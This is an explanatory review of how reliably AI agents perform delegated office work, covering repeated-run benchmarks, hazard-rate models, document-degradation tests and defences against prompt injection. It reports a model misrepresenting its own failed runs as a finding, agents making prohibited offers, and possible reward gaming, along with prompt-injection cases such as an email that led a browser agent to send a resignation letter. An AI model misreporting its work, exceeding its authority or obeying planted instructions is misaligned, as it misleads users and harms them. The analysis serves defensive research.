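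Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch grades the output as it would grade an employee's, and a score of 100% means that it could hand the task over to the model. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They stress that a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in every piece of work, so the score does not mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation.

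One of the mistakes was an integrity failure. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up would have had little reason to doubt the finding.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. A top place on the index therefore doesn't show that a model can take over an employee's task.

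The models failed every task partly because of which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. The models also did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgment, as people who attribute the failures to training and grading would expect.

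### Repeated runs of the newest models

Several tests from autumn 2026 ran recent models more than once on each task. *CoworkerBench* (2026) gives an agent everyday office work in a simulated organisation. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 68.2% of the tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84% at least once but only 50% every time. In half of the 32 tasks with mixed results, the agent did something the task prohibited in at least one failing run. For example, an agent dealing with an advertiser handled the job properly on one run and made an unapproved offer on another.

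If the agent had a 68.2% chance of solving each task, it would have solved only about 32% of them three times in a row. The actual figure is higher, so there are some tasks it does dependably, but it is hard for the person delegating to know in advance which ones.

In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of difficult software tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had the broadest ability but was less consistent than GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but it earned full credit on all five runs for only 9 tasks, compared with 15 for GPT-6 Astra. The overall score was especially misleading for Claude Fable 5.1. Its scores on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, but the increases and decreases cancelled out, so its overall score hardly changed from one run of the benchmark to the next.

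In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. The share of tasks whose results changed between runs ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another, on identical tasks. Inconsistency therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and developers may be able to reduce it.

The best sign that reliability rises with capability comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2, one of the models in the Princeton study, had an average success rate of 46% on single runs and an estimated 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. That chance was 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47% for GPT-6 Astra, whose single-run average was 58%. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose by about a quarter, while the estimated chance of succeeding all 20 times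 roughly quadrupled.

More capable models don't always repeat their successes, though. In the same test, Kimi-K3 solved 94% of tasks at least once in 20 runs, the highest share of any model, but had only an 18% chance of solving a task every time. A treasurer who saw a demonstration of each model might well choose Kimi-K3 over GPT-6 Astra and then get much less dependable work.

### A floor or a lag

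If each generation of models fails less often on a fixed set of tasks, reliability is rising with capability but lagging behind it. The 80% and 99% horizons would then grow as fast as the 50% horizon but reach any given length later. Based on the first figures for GPT-5 and a doubling time of 131 days, later models' 80% horizon would reach GPT-5's 50% horizon in about 11 months, and their 99% horizon would reach it in about three years. A treasurer who waited long enough could then delegate the merge with confidence.

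The failure rate has a floor if, on tasks well within models' ability, it levels off above zero even as models become able to complete longer tasks. One of the alternative curves in METR's technical note has such a floor. It multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so the model fails at least one task in 200, however short the task is. Under that curve, the model has a 99% horizon but no 99.9% horizon. In METR's comparison, this curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting about as well as the standard curve did, so it is unclear from the data whether such a floor exists.

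The title of *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) refers to a "reliability floor" on elementary tasks, where a basic error can ruin a larger task. But a failure rate measured once shows only the current minimum. To show that the floor is lasting, researchers would have to find the same rate in later, more capable models.

For failures that are still common, present evidence favours a lag in reliability over a floor on the failure rate. The length of tasks that models complete with 80% success has grown along with the length at 50%, and success over 20 runs has risen steeply between OpenAI's models. The Princeton study's consistency metric can fall while the number of dependable tasks rises, so its small gains are weaker evidence for a floor than they appear. For failures rarer than about one in 100, the evidence hardly favours either.

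A floor on the failure rate would matter more for tasks that are delegated more often. At one failure in 200, a monthly ledger merge would go wrong about once in 17 years, while a company whose agent processes 2,000 receipts a day would get about ten wrong every day. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts at a task takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and METR usually makes only six to eight attempts at each of its tasks.

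## Whether errors build up over long delegated work

In much delegated work, a system works on files it produced earlier, so its errors can carry forward. The treasurer's system may regroup a ledger in January, add a column in February and convert a currency in March, each time working on the file it produced the month before. If it garbles an amount in January, the amount is still wrong in March, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. By contrast, when a monthly ledger merge starts from clean records each time, an error in March doesn't affect April.

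Damage can accumulate this way even if the system makes new errors at a steady rate. The damage would be worse if the error rate rose as the work went on, for example because one mistake led to others. A short trial would then make a long job look much safer than it is.

### Undoing every edit

DELEGATE-52, the benchmark by Laban and colleagues that includes the Hack Club ledger, measures accumulated damage without needing a correct answer for every edit. It pairs each edit with its inverse, such as the split and the merge in the treasurer's job. The same model makes both edits, the second in a new session with no memory of the original document. Each pair is one round trip, or two interactions. The next pair starts from the resulting document, including any errors, and the process continues for ten round trips. Where an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of sections,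 the model is instructed to record it in a separate file.

The benchmark has 310 work environments in 52 domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. A typical environment has a document of 3,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which the edits don't require. Each domain has its own program that breaks the document into parts, such as ledger entries or ingredients, and compares them with the original.

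General-purpose comparisons did not work well enough to replace these programs. GPT-5.4's ratings of how well documents had been preserved had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the programs' scores, and only 0.47 when the two versions of a document were similar in length. Language model judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors, so a treasurer who asked a second model whether the ledger was intact could easily be told that it was when it wasn't.

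The round-trip method can't show which of the two edits went wrong, and it can't test tasks that have no exact inverse, such as summarising the year's spending for the board. A model that returned the ledger unsplit would also get a perfect score. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. It classified 94% of them as full or partial attempts at the instruction, and about one in six of all the steps as partial. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

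### What twenty interactions do to a document

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preserved 80.9% of document content after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost an average of about 25%. Python code was almost undamaged, but they judged even Gemini 3.1 Pro ready for delegated work in only 11 of the 52 domains.

Models did best on repetitive, formal documents and worst on ordinary prose. After a single round trip, GPT-5.2 scored 97.3% on science and engineering files, 91.5% on structured records such as accounts, and 89.9% on everyday documents. Edits that involved splitting, merging or classifying, as the treasurer's do, were slightly harder than average. The number of operations combined in an edit mattered more: GPT-5.2 averaged 94.0% on edits with one operation and 82.6% on those with five.

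Further tests varied the conditions. The results for GPT-5.4 were as follows.

| Condition | Preserved after 2 interactions | Preserved after 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Without distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With basic tools | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Document of 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Document of 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The last two rows come from a separate test on five domains, including accounting, with no distractor files. In both tests, a short trial would have missed most of the harm. Distractor files lowered scores by 0.4 points after one round trip and 6.3 after ten. The score gap between the shortest and longest documents grew from about 7 points to more than 31. On these figures, a treasurer would see far less damage with ten small ledgers than with one large one, provided the job never required the model to handle them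 all together.

The damage grew more slowly than simple compounding would predict. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of the remaining content on every round trip, 56% would have been left after ten, but 71.5% was left. In a longer test of 100 interactions, its score dropped below 60% and was still falling at the end, though more slowly than at the start.

Repetition may explain part of this. Each environment had only five to ten pairs of edits, so the later round trips mostly repeated earlier ones. GPT-5.4 preserved 87.1% of the content when a run used the same pair of edits ten times, and 66.9% when the edits varied. A treasurer who asks for something different every month should expect results closer to the lower figure.

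### A few large errors

In individual runs, most round trips did almost no harm and a few did a great deal, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least ten points. These failures accounted for at least 80% of the total loss for every model they tested.

By the end of ten round trips, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had suffered at least one critical failure. These failures lowered scores by 19.2 points averaged over all runs, or about 50 points for each run that had any. Gemini's average loss of 19% therefore combines a majority of runs with little damage and a large minority that lost about half the document's score. A treasurer can't plan around a 19% loss, because a ledger is likely to end up either nearly intact or useless.

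Stronger models fail less often than weak ones, but their failures are harder to notice. When weak models fail, they mostly delete content. Missing entries explain 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, and the treasurer would notice a ledger that had shrunk by a third. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, deletion explains only 22% to 27% of the loss. Most of their damage is corruption, where the expected number of entries is present but some of the content is wrong, so counting lines would not reveal it.

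Errors sometimes caused more errors. In the worst-scoring round trips, 8% of the editing steps were impossible to carry out because earlier mistakes had removed or garbled what the instruction referred to. For example, if January's edit merges two expense categories by mistake, February's instruction to split one of them can't be followed because that category no longer exists separately.

### Newer models and better harnesses

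The strongest evidence that these results are not permanent is the improvement between models on the benchmark itself. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of content after 20 interactions, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, preserved 71.5%. Most of the loss disappeared in 16 months without any change in the models' basic design. Developers have since replaced all the leading models in the test, but no one seems to have published a rerun on their successors.

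The harness also affects the results. Laban and colleagues built a simple one for the tests with tools, which let the model read files, write files and run Python. The four GPT models they tried all scored 3 to 9 points lower with it. In a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it back is the same rewriting "with an extra step". Current coding agents have commands that replace or insert a passage and leave the rest untouched. He was confident that an experienced engineer could get better results by improving the harness.

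He is clearly right about small corrections. If the agent replaces only the characters of one wrong date, it can't garble a payment 300 lines further down. Splitting a ledger requires moving every line, but a script could still copy each line exactly and leave the model to decide only the line's category. Willison acknowledged that the Python tool made this possible. GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for 10%, so the models often rewrote files themselves when they had a safer method. The experiment therefore shows that access to tools is not enough, but it provides little evidence about a harness that forces the model to use them well.

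In May 2026 the researchers limited their claims in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that doesn't measure whether models completed their tasks or satisfied users. It puts the loss for strong models at 19% to 34%, and below 1% for Python. It adds that production systems can reduce such damage with verification loops and specialised tools. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and the note gives no measurements of them.

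### Newer products on office files

A test from September 2026 shows that newer systems still damage content they should leave alone. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent, running a model labelled gpt-6-sol) on 170 editing tasks. Their benchmark, OfficeEditBench, uses ordinary spreadsheet, presentation and document files. To pass, a product must make every required change and leave all protected content unchanged.

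| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy tasks, one file each | 86% | 58% | 84% |
| 70 medium tasks, some with linked files | 53% | 50% | 63% |
| 50 hard tasks, three linked files each | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible. On the hard tasks, it delivered 49 complete sets of files that opened normally, and the checker found changes to protected document text in all 49. No product completed all the requested changes on any hard task, so side effects alone don't explain why none passed.

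The checker is strict and sometimes wrong. It rejected a chart because Codex had entered an exact electricity total and the reference answer was rounded. No independent human reviewer checked Wu and Wu's results, and some of WorkBuddy's runs included retries. The hard tasks reuse only four sets of business files. A score of zero means that no output was perfect by the checker's rules, though many of the files could still have been useful.

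OfficeEditBench doesn't directly measure whether errors build up, because each task is a single request. But its examples suggest which errors would grow. If an agent made a hidden worksheet visible, further edits wouldn't make that mistake worse. In another task, according to the person who ran WorkBuddy, the agent replaced a formula for an average with its current value. The value was correct at the time, but it would no longer update when someone corrected the underlying data, so the spreadsheet could become more wrong every month without the model making another mistake.

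### A constant chance of failure

METR's time horizons show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted METR's results with the simplest curve in survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The curve assumes a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of work, given none so far, stays the same throughout the task. Ord measures the work by how long a person would need for it.

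Radioactive atoms decay according to the same rule, so on this theory each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon h. The chance of completing a task of length t is

p = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Turning the formula around gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability p:

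t = h × (ln p / ln 0.5)

For a success rate of 99%, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.0145. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest METR considers reliably measurable, would therefore have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

Ord suggested that a constant hazard arises because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing at any of them ruins the whole. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from their own mistakes. People seemed to do better. METR's human testers succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and at more than 20% of those that take 12 hours, while a constant hazard would predict 0.4% at 12 hours. (The paper prints 6.25%, which is what its formula gives for six hours.)

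### A chance of failure that declines

Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted in February 2026 a new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had used a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k, to the formula:

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the work goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Ord was persuaded because k came out significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since adding a parameter to a curve always makes it fit at least as well. Most values of k were around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

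The longest task for a given success rate is now

t = h × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

With k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon drops from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds. The table compares the chance of success at other task lengths, with the 50% horizon kept at 16 hours in every column.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
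| 1 minute | 99.9% | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

With the correction, long tasks succeed more often and short tasks less often than under Ord's original model. This is a problem for most delegation, because people hand over work without checking it when they expect it to succeed almost every time, and the tasks that meet this standard are much shorter under the corrected model.

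The short end of the curve is also the least certain part. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". The last column of the table gives another reason for doubt, because it implies that people with a 16-hour horizon would fail about one in 19 one-minute tasks. In the research that METR cites, people fail one in 100 trivial tasks or fewer. If the curve exaggerates short-task failures for people, it may do so for models too.

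Hamilton's results also bear on the view that training can fix the failures. As models improved, their hazard fell at every stage of a task, but k hardly changed, so training hasn't given them the steep decline in hazard seen in people. That decline could come from noticing and repairing mistakes, which this view expects better training to teach. But k is only an indirect sign of repair, and Ord points out that a lower k isn't better in itself, because for the same 50% horizon it means more failures on short tasks.

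### Following the same document

METR's data can't show directly whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. The curves compare success across tasks of different lengths, and they don't track the chance of failure from hour to hour within one task. Longer tasks also tend to be harder in other ways. DELEGATE-52 tests this more directly because it follows the same document through ten round trips.

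Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of runs on the first round trip. If that rate had stayed constant, the share of runs with at least one critical failure after ten would have been

1 − 0.935¹⁰ = 49%

The actual share was 38%. Other models show the same pattern.

| Model | Runs hit on the first round trip | Predicted after ten at a constant rate | Observed after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
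| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 49% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 77% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 78% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.3% | 95% | 80% |

The Weibull curves through the first and last figures have a k between 0.67 and 0.85. These values are not strictly comparable with Hamilton's, because they are based on round trips instead of hours of human work, but both sets suggest that the failure rate falls as the work goes on. For Gemini, the chance of a first critical failure averaged about 6% per round trip in the first half of the run and a little over 3% in the second.

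The failure rate among intact documents can fall even if the model gets no better at looking after them. Suppose that half the documents are completely safe and the other half have a constant 13% chance of a critical failure on each round trip. The overall rate on the first round trip is 6.5%. As the vulnerable documents fail, the safe ones make up a growing share of those still intact, so the failure rate among intact documents falls. After ten round trips, 38% of runs in this example have had a critical failure, the same as Gemini's actual figure.

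Ord raised this possibility for METR's tasks in a footnote to his first paper. In DELEGATE-52 it probably explains much of the decline, since Python files were almost undamaged while other domains did badly. The repeated edits may account for some of the rest. Early mistakes sometimes caused later ones, but the damage builds up mainly because it stays in the file. The results don't show critical failures becoming more frequent as the work goes on.

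Those who think failures follow from how language models work are therefore right that unchecked errors accumulate, but errors accumulate so much more slowly in newer generations of models that DELEGATE-52 can't show where this slowing will end. Laban and colleagues suggest using their environments for training, with a reward for returning a document intact. They warn that a model could exploit this reward by leaving the document unedited, or by attaching a copy of the original to restore later. A grader would have to check the edit itself as well as the final result.

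People who trust the surrounding system offer the simplest remedy, which is to keep the original and start each new job from it. DELEGATE-52 deliberately leaves out the precautions they recommend. The model doesn't get the original again after the first edit, so it can't restore a payment it has lost. A treasurer who starts each job from the original faces the damage of one round trip each time. For GPT-5.4 that was about 6% of the content, which is still far too much for a set of accounts, but the damage wouldn't grow from month to month.

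When each step of the work builds on the previous result, how best to divide it depends on why the hazard declines. Suppose a 16-hour task with a 50% chance of success is split into 16 one-hour jobs, each given to a fresh agent. If the hazard falls as an agent gets further into a task, every fresh agent starts where the hazard is highest. With k = 0.6, each job succeeds 88% of the time, and all 16 succeed only 12% of the time. If the decline only reflects a mixture of easy and hard tasks, splitting leaves the overall chance at 50%. A reliable check after each hour would help in both cases, because the treasurer could repeat a failed job before anything else depended on it. With an 88% success rate and independent attempts, the 16 jobs would take about 18 attempts on average.

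## Whether outside text can be kept from giving orders

A treasurer asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's unread emails. One is a newsletter with a line in tiny print asking any AI that reads it to put the newsletter at the top of its summary. If the assistant does so, the prompt injection has worked. It does no real harm, but the sender has made a choice that belonged to the treasurer.

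The damage depends on what else the assistant can do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company found in its own testing of Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. The attacker sent the user an email containing an instruction to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation instead.

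### Why an average failure rate is no comfort

An average failure rate holds for ordinary inputs, but an attacker chooses the input. If 1% of wordings get past a model and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 87% after 200. An attacker can also buy the same product, practise on it in private and send the treasurer only the wording that worked. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) likewise points out that if a guard correctly refuses forbidden access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%.

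Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much harder to attack than others. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 tries at that rate. The measured success rate after 200 tries was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker a lot, though less than they would if they were independent.

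### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Attackers can also learn from their failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A program generated many attack texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and built the next round from the most successful texts. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

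The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The table gives the results for eight of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text with special delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
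| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

On a fixed list of known attacks, the first two defences had let through as few as 1% and MetaSecAlign 2%. A low rate on a fixed list is therefore weak evidence of how well a defence will do against an attacker who studies it. People were still better attackers than programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

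Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notices, so the detectors could not have blocked them without also blocking many genuine notices. Raghavan and Schneier had argued by analogy that filters have this trade-off, and these results support their argument, at least for the detectors in the study.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see the detector's confidence score. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. A detector would help the treasurer against a careless spammer, but not against a supplier with the time and motive to get past it.

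### The repair that worked for databases

Security engineers have solved a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the website pastes it into its own command. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the website sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database can't interpret anything the visitor types as part of the command.

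David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models have no counterpart to this repair, because they process commands and data as a single stream of tokens. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He advises developers to treat the model as "inherently confusable" and limit what it can do when confused. If they can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

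OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its Atlas browser two weeks later, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Because OpenAI sells the browser, this admission is more persuasive than a claim of success would have been. The company had used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker, which could test attacks on a simulated copy of the browser's agent and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it found. It expects this cycle to make attacks harder and more expensive, and compares the problem to online scams.

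Some researchers have tried to build the missing separation into the model. One method, StruQ, puts the request and the outside text in separate fields and trains the model to obey only the request field. It also removes the field markers from the outside text so that attackers cannot fake a request by copying them. StruQ still failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried, usually because the attacker disguised the text as a message from the system's operator.

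ASIDE, a design that Zverev and colleagues published in 2025, goes further by changing how words enter the model. It rotates the list of numbers that represents each word of outside text, so the model receives different numbers for "write" in a receipt than for "write" in the treasurer's request. This removes the overlap between single words that Pant and colleagues relied on for part of their argument. Models built this way did better on standard injection benchmarks, but fixed benchmarks had also made earlier defences look stronger than they were. The model must still learn to ignore commands in rotated text, and nothing guarantees that it always will.

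### Rates measured in 2026

Training has made successful attacks much rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 6.5% against its predecessor, Fable 5. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

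The competitors developed these attacks against other models. Anthropic leaves out the models they targeted directly, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. The card also reports harder tests of Fable 5.1, most of which use an attacker optimised on the test scenarios.

| Test | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken despite safeguards |
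|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The safeguards are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The attacks in the browser test were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and each scenario allowed only ten attempts, versus 200 in the other tests. The lack of successful attacks in the browser test is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the browser agent would handle attacks designed for it.

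The first two rows show how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker. The model and the 40 scenarios were the same, but training the attacker longer and on more varied attacks raised its success rate sixfold. Even with safeguards, the stronger attacker eventually succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

An unrelated safety measure explains much of this result. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that detects hacking misuse, and when it triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened for about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test, and every attack that succeeded without the probes did so when Opus 4.8 was answering. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

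That is the best evidence so far that training might nearly close the gap. But the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, and these probably included many of the strongest attacks. Fable 5.1 might have done worse on those than on the 2,826 that remained. Customers also get the whole product, which includes the older model.

Anthropic describes its stronger attacker as a stress test, since real attackers usually don't know the exact task and would risk detection by trying 200 times. David C likewise recommends logging failed tool calls, because they may reveal someone still refining an attack. Both points are fair for a system that attackers can reach only from outside, but they apply less to products that anyone can buy and practise on.

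Other results from 2026 also depend on who is attacking. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company trained a stronger automated attacker because its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says had resisted every other known benchmark. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but one working attack shows that a model isn't immune.

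### CaMeL

Even if no model can reliably ignore planted instructions, the harness can stop them from having any effect. The best-known design for this is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal that builds on CaMeL, describes how the original design works. Suppose the treasurer asks the system to find the printing company's latest invoice in the mailbox and email the amount to the bookkeeper.

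1. The planner, a language model that sees only the treasurer's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the invoice, extracts the amount and emails it to the bookkeeper's address from the contacts list.
2. The interpreter, an ordinary program, runs this plan. Only the interpreter can call tools, and it fetches the invoice.
3. The reader, a second language model, receives the invoice and a question about the amount. It has no tools and can only return an answer.
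4. The interpreter stores the answer and tags it with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function that checks the tags. A policy might allow an email only if its address came from a trusted source and the recipient may read its contents.

An instruction hidden in the invoice reaches only the reader. It might make the reader return $1,840 instead of $1,480, and the bookkeeper would then receive a false amount. It can't add a payment or a second email, because the planner finished the plan before any model read the invoice. The design resembles a parameterised query, in which the command is complete before the untrusted text arrives. The system around a model can therefore separate commands from data, although David C is right that the model's prompt does not.

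The first three steps alone would leave private data exposed. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the plan is to answer an email using private notes. The attacker can't change the plan, but a planted instruction can make the reader quote the notes in its answer, which the plan then sends. Tags prevent this, because the reader's answer counts as private if any of its inputs was private. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the reader takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. A planted instruction can't change the subject or body of the message, and the address keeps its untrusted tag, so a policy can block the message or refer it to the user.

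*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* notes that tags are not enough for every plan if they follow data but not the choices a program makes. For example, a plan might send "yes" if a charity's reserves exceed a certain sum and "no" otherwise. Neither word is private, but the recipient learns whether the reserves exceed that sum, which is. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python, such as errors that redirect a program, make it hard to guarantee where information flows, and recommends a simpler language built for the purpose.

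Someone also has to write the policies. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the right permissions depend on the task. An agent asked to comment on a report in a software project needs write access to one comment box, while an agent asked to summarise the report needs no write access. An app developer can set permissions in advance, but an agent's task isn't known until the user types it.

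CaMeL moderately reduced the number of tasks completed in tests. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents that use tools, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that the system completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence, a relative reduction of about one-twelfth. These figures are from 2025, and the loss on other kinds of work could be much larger.

Five of CaMeL's designers also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the strongest evidence against the rival defences is not fully independent of CaMeL. But CaMeL's main protection does not depend on those results, because its planner never sees the outside text and so cannot be influenced by its wording.

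### Which abilities to combine

Most people who use an agent can't build an interpreter, but they can often choose which accounts and tools to connect. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison offered a simple rule that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Such an agent can read a planted instruction, look up the donors' addresses and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this theft, because each step depends on one of them.

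An assistant that reads and sends email has all three abilities by default. Ordinary restrictions may not help much. *Operationalizing CaMeL* observes that if a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make the assistant send private data in a plausible message.

An agent that can't send anything can still do harm other than theft, such as deleting the ledger. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third ability to include changing anything, as well as communicating externally. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the three abilities in one session. If the task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

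The agent doing the treasurer's merge reads suppliers' receipts and has access to the accounts, so it already has two. It can prepare a merged file, but the treasurer or a checking program should approve the file before it replaces the ledger. Splitting the work into two sessions doesn't necessarily avoid the limit, because if the first session copies a supplier's note into the merged file, the second session reads untrusted text too. The handoff is safe from planted instructions only if it consists of restricted values such as dates and amounts, as in the design by Jacob and colleagues.

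Both rules are rough guides, and two abilities can still be dangerous. An agent that reads comments from strangers and can edit the charity's public website could post something libellous without seeing private data. The amount of untrusted content is also easy to underestimate. OpenAI includes attachments, calendar invitations and shared documents as well as web pages. Following the same logic as the two rules, it advises Atlas users to stay logged out of accounts the task doesn't need, check each confirmation request, and give narrow instructions instead of asking the agent to deal with the whole inbox.

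### When outside text has to decide the action

Models' weakness to orders in outside text seems to come from their design. Newer models resist far more attacks, but attackers who adapt have broken most of the trained defences that researchers have seriously tested, and today's models have no internal boundary between instructions and outside text that would guarantee a defence holds. This is not proof, and Fable 5.1's clean record on the requests it answered itself is a reason to keep testing. A different model design, such as ASIDE, might also succeed.

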